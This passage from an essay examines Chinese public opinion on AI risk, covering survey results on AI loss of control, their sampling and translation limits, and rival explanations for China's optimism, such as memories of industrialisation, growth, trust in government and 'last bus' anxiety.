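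The evidence about behaviour is better, though it concerns a smaller danger. In 2026 the state issued several warnings about the security risks of OpenClaw, the agent whose add-ons worried Xue. Thousands of people, including pensioners and housewives, still queued outside technology companies to have engineers install it on their phones. Zilan Qian describes this in *China's Last Bus*, an essay in the American magazine Asterisk. A concrete official warning about a named product presumably has more effect than a professor's remarks about superintelligence, but there is no count of the people who heeded the warnings and stayed at home.

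Liu had accepted the danger but carried on. He wrote that if he slowed down or even sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would end his career just the same, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". His remedy was to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. That is nearly the opposite of the delayed releases that Yao and Zhang Yaqin asked for in London.

### What the polls can and cannot measure

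No Chinese survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included a question about superintelligence. The published survey figures on AI catastrophe come from 2023 and 2024, before Zeng's interview in People's Daily, Xi's speech at WAIC and the accidents of summer 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | Online panel in China | Does AI have more benefits than drawbacks? | 78% yes |
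| Center for Long-Term AI, 2023 | Chinese respondents | Should training beyond GPT-4 pause for six months or more? | 27% yes |
| The Paper, March 2024 | Readers, mostly under 35 | Might AI's development lead to loss of control? | 63% yes |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 elite students | Might AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes |
| University of Queensland and KPMG, 2025 | Chinese respondents | Will you trust AI's output and share information with it at work? | 73% yes |

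The surveys behind the 63% and 17% figures took place only weeks apart, but they had different respondents, and one question was about losing control while the other was about the survival of humanity. The large gap therefore need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

The most obvious weakness of the polls is sampling. In 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* concluded that none of the available polls was fully representative, and that those about frontier AI were not representative at all. Ipsos polls people online and usually cautions that its panels in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. About a third of Chinese people live in the countryside. A farmer or a retired miner might be less optimistic about AI than an office worker in Shenzhen, or might have no opinion.

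Respondents may also be careful about what they say. Corvino and Li found their students through "Treehole", an online message board that each university restricts to its own students. They paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan, and students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive the money. Asked about this on the forum LessWrong, one of the two researchers said that they had not needed official approval and that the students they met did not seem at all worried about taking part. The survey answers support him, because students most often ranked surveillance first among AI's dangers, and surveillance is a more sensitive subject in China than AI escaping human control.

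Respondents are more likely to answer out of deference when asked whether the government should regulate AI. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed their answer to it. None of these AI surveys is known to have used the method.

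Translation causes smaller problems. English-speaking researchers use "transformative AI" for systems that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Corvino and Li translated it as 前沿人工智能, "frontier AI", because Chinese readers would know that phrase better. But frontier AI already exists and transformative AI may not, so a student could fear transformative AI without fearing frontier AI. Qian points out that even "trust" is ambiguous. People who say they trust AI may mean that its answers are right, or that it offers an opportunity they must not miss.

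### Why Chinese respondents sound optimistic

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) contrasts high optimism among China's policymakers and public with the worry common in the West. In Stanford's index, more than 85% of people in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Some Chinese warnings about AI did, however, appear in People's Daily.

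Xue offered a historical explanation in his July 2026 interview with People's Daily, which Pekingnology translated. He said that Europe and the United States went through the earlier industrial revolutions themselves and that the painful adjustments remain part of their collective memory, while the technologies were already mature by the time they reached China. He also said that Chinese people tend to be curious about new things and eager to try them.

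The theory has some support from abroad. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Most of the countries where people were more excited industrialised late. But many Chinese people in their fifties remember a very painful economic transformation, whereas nobody alive remembers the first industrial revolution.

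Qian's essay is about that transformation. In the late 1990s the Chinese government let many unprofitable state enterprises merge or collapse. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, with the heaviest losses in the industrial north-east. In Tiexi, a district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Many also lost the housing, clinics and schools that their employers had provided. Xue could reply that these workers blamed market reform, not machines, so the experience did not teach them to fear technology.

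Qian thinks it taught them to fear being left behind. She borrows the anthropologist Xiang Biao's phrase "last bus", which describes the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will not get another. People once saw English lessons this way, and later coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 people queued for OpenClaw. In her account, frightened people and enthusiastic people behave the same way and give pollsters the same answers. In one survey she cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

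Xue partly agrees with her. When his interviewer suggested that a fear of falling behind dominates China's collective memory, he answered that this concern "certainly exists". The Ipsos survey also partly supports Qian's view of mixed feelings. Across its 32 countries, almost as many people say AI makes them nervous as say it makes them excited, and often they are the same people. But this shows that pollsters can separate the two feelings by asking about each, so her complaint applies best to surveys that ask only whether AI is good or bad.

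Recent growth is a simpler explanation. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres in 2025, and people who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Someone who has seen technology improve daily life so quickly has reason to expect more of the same. But growth can't be the whole explanation, because Latin American economies have grown slowly for more than a decade and people there are excited about AI too.

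Trust in the government would explain why people feel able to enjoy a technology they also consider risky. The students who wanted regulation were mostly optimistic, and Kuo's account of pulling the plug depends on a state that can act fast. Latin America is again hard to explain this way, since trust in government is low in much of the region.

Media content can also affect how audiences receive the warnings. Censors have removed widely read posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state outlets have compared fears for taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. But propaganda does not always work. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that mentions Windows 98, as "New Bot", in praise of AI and robots. Qian reports that the remake was not a hit. People kept listening to the original and left comments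 mourning the optimism of that time. One commenter heard "pessimism hidden inside a melody that looks happy". Qian chose these comments as illustrations, so they can't show how common the feeling is.

All these explanations fit a single national figure of 85%, but they make different predictions about who in China would be less optimistic and what would change people's minds.

| Explanation | Who should be less optimistic | What should reduce optimism |
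|---|---|---|
| No memory of painful industrialisation | Families who lost work in the 1990s | A painful change caused by AI itself |
| Recent growth | Young people who can't find work | A long period of stagnation |
| Trust in the government | People who distrust it | An AI accident that officials handle badly |
| Media content | People who often read uncensored foreign news | More warnings on state television |
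| Fear of missing the last bus | No particular group, but anxiety should be high among keen users | A society in which people can safely ignore AI |

The north-east and the Pearl River Delta, the manufacturing region next to Hong Kong, would make a good comparison. The delta's economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, while the north-east was losing its factories. If people in Shenyang are much less positive about AI than people in Shenzhen, that would support both the growth theory and Xue's emphasis on painful memories. If they are equally keen but more afraid, Qian is probably right. Young adults could help distinguish Xue's theory from the growth theory. They don't remember the layoffs, but youth unemployment is close to 17%, so only the growth theory predicts they will be gloomy.

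The effect of the warnings themselves would be easier to test. Researchers could show Zeng's remarks from *News Weekly* to a random half of a large sample and an unrelated clip to the rest, then ask everyone whether AI could escape human control and whether developers should slow down. If the first group was more worried but no more likely to favor slowing down, Zeng would have convinced people of the danger but not of his remedy. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the worry had lasted.
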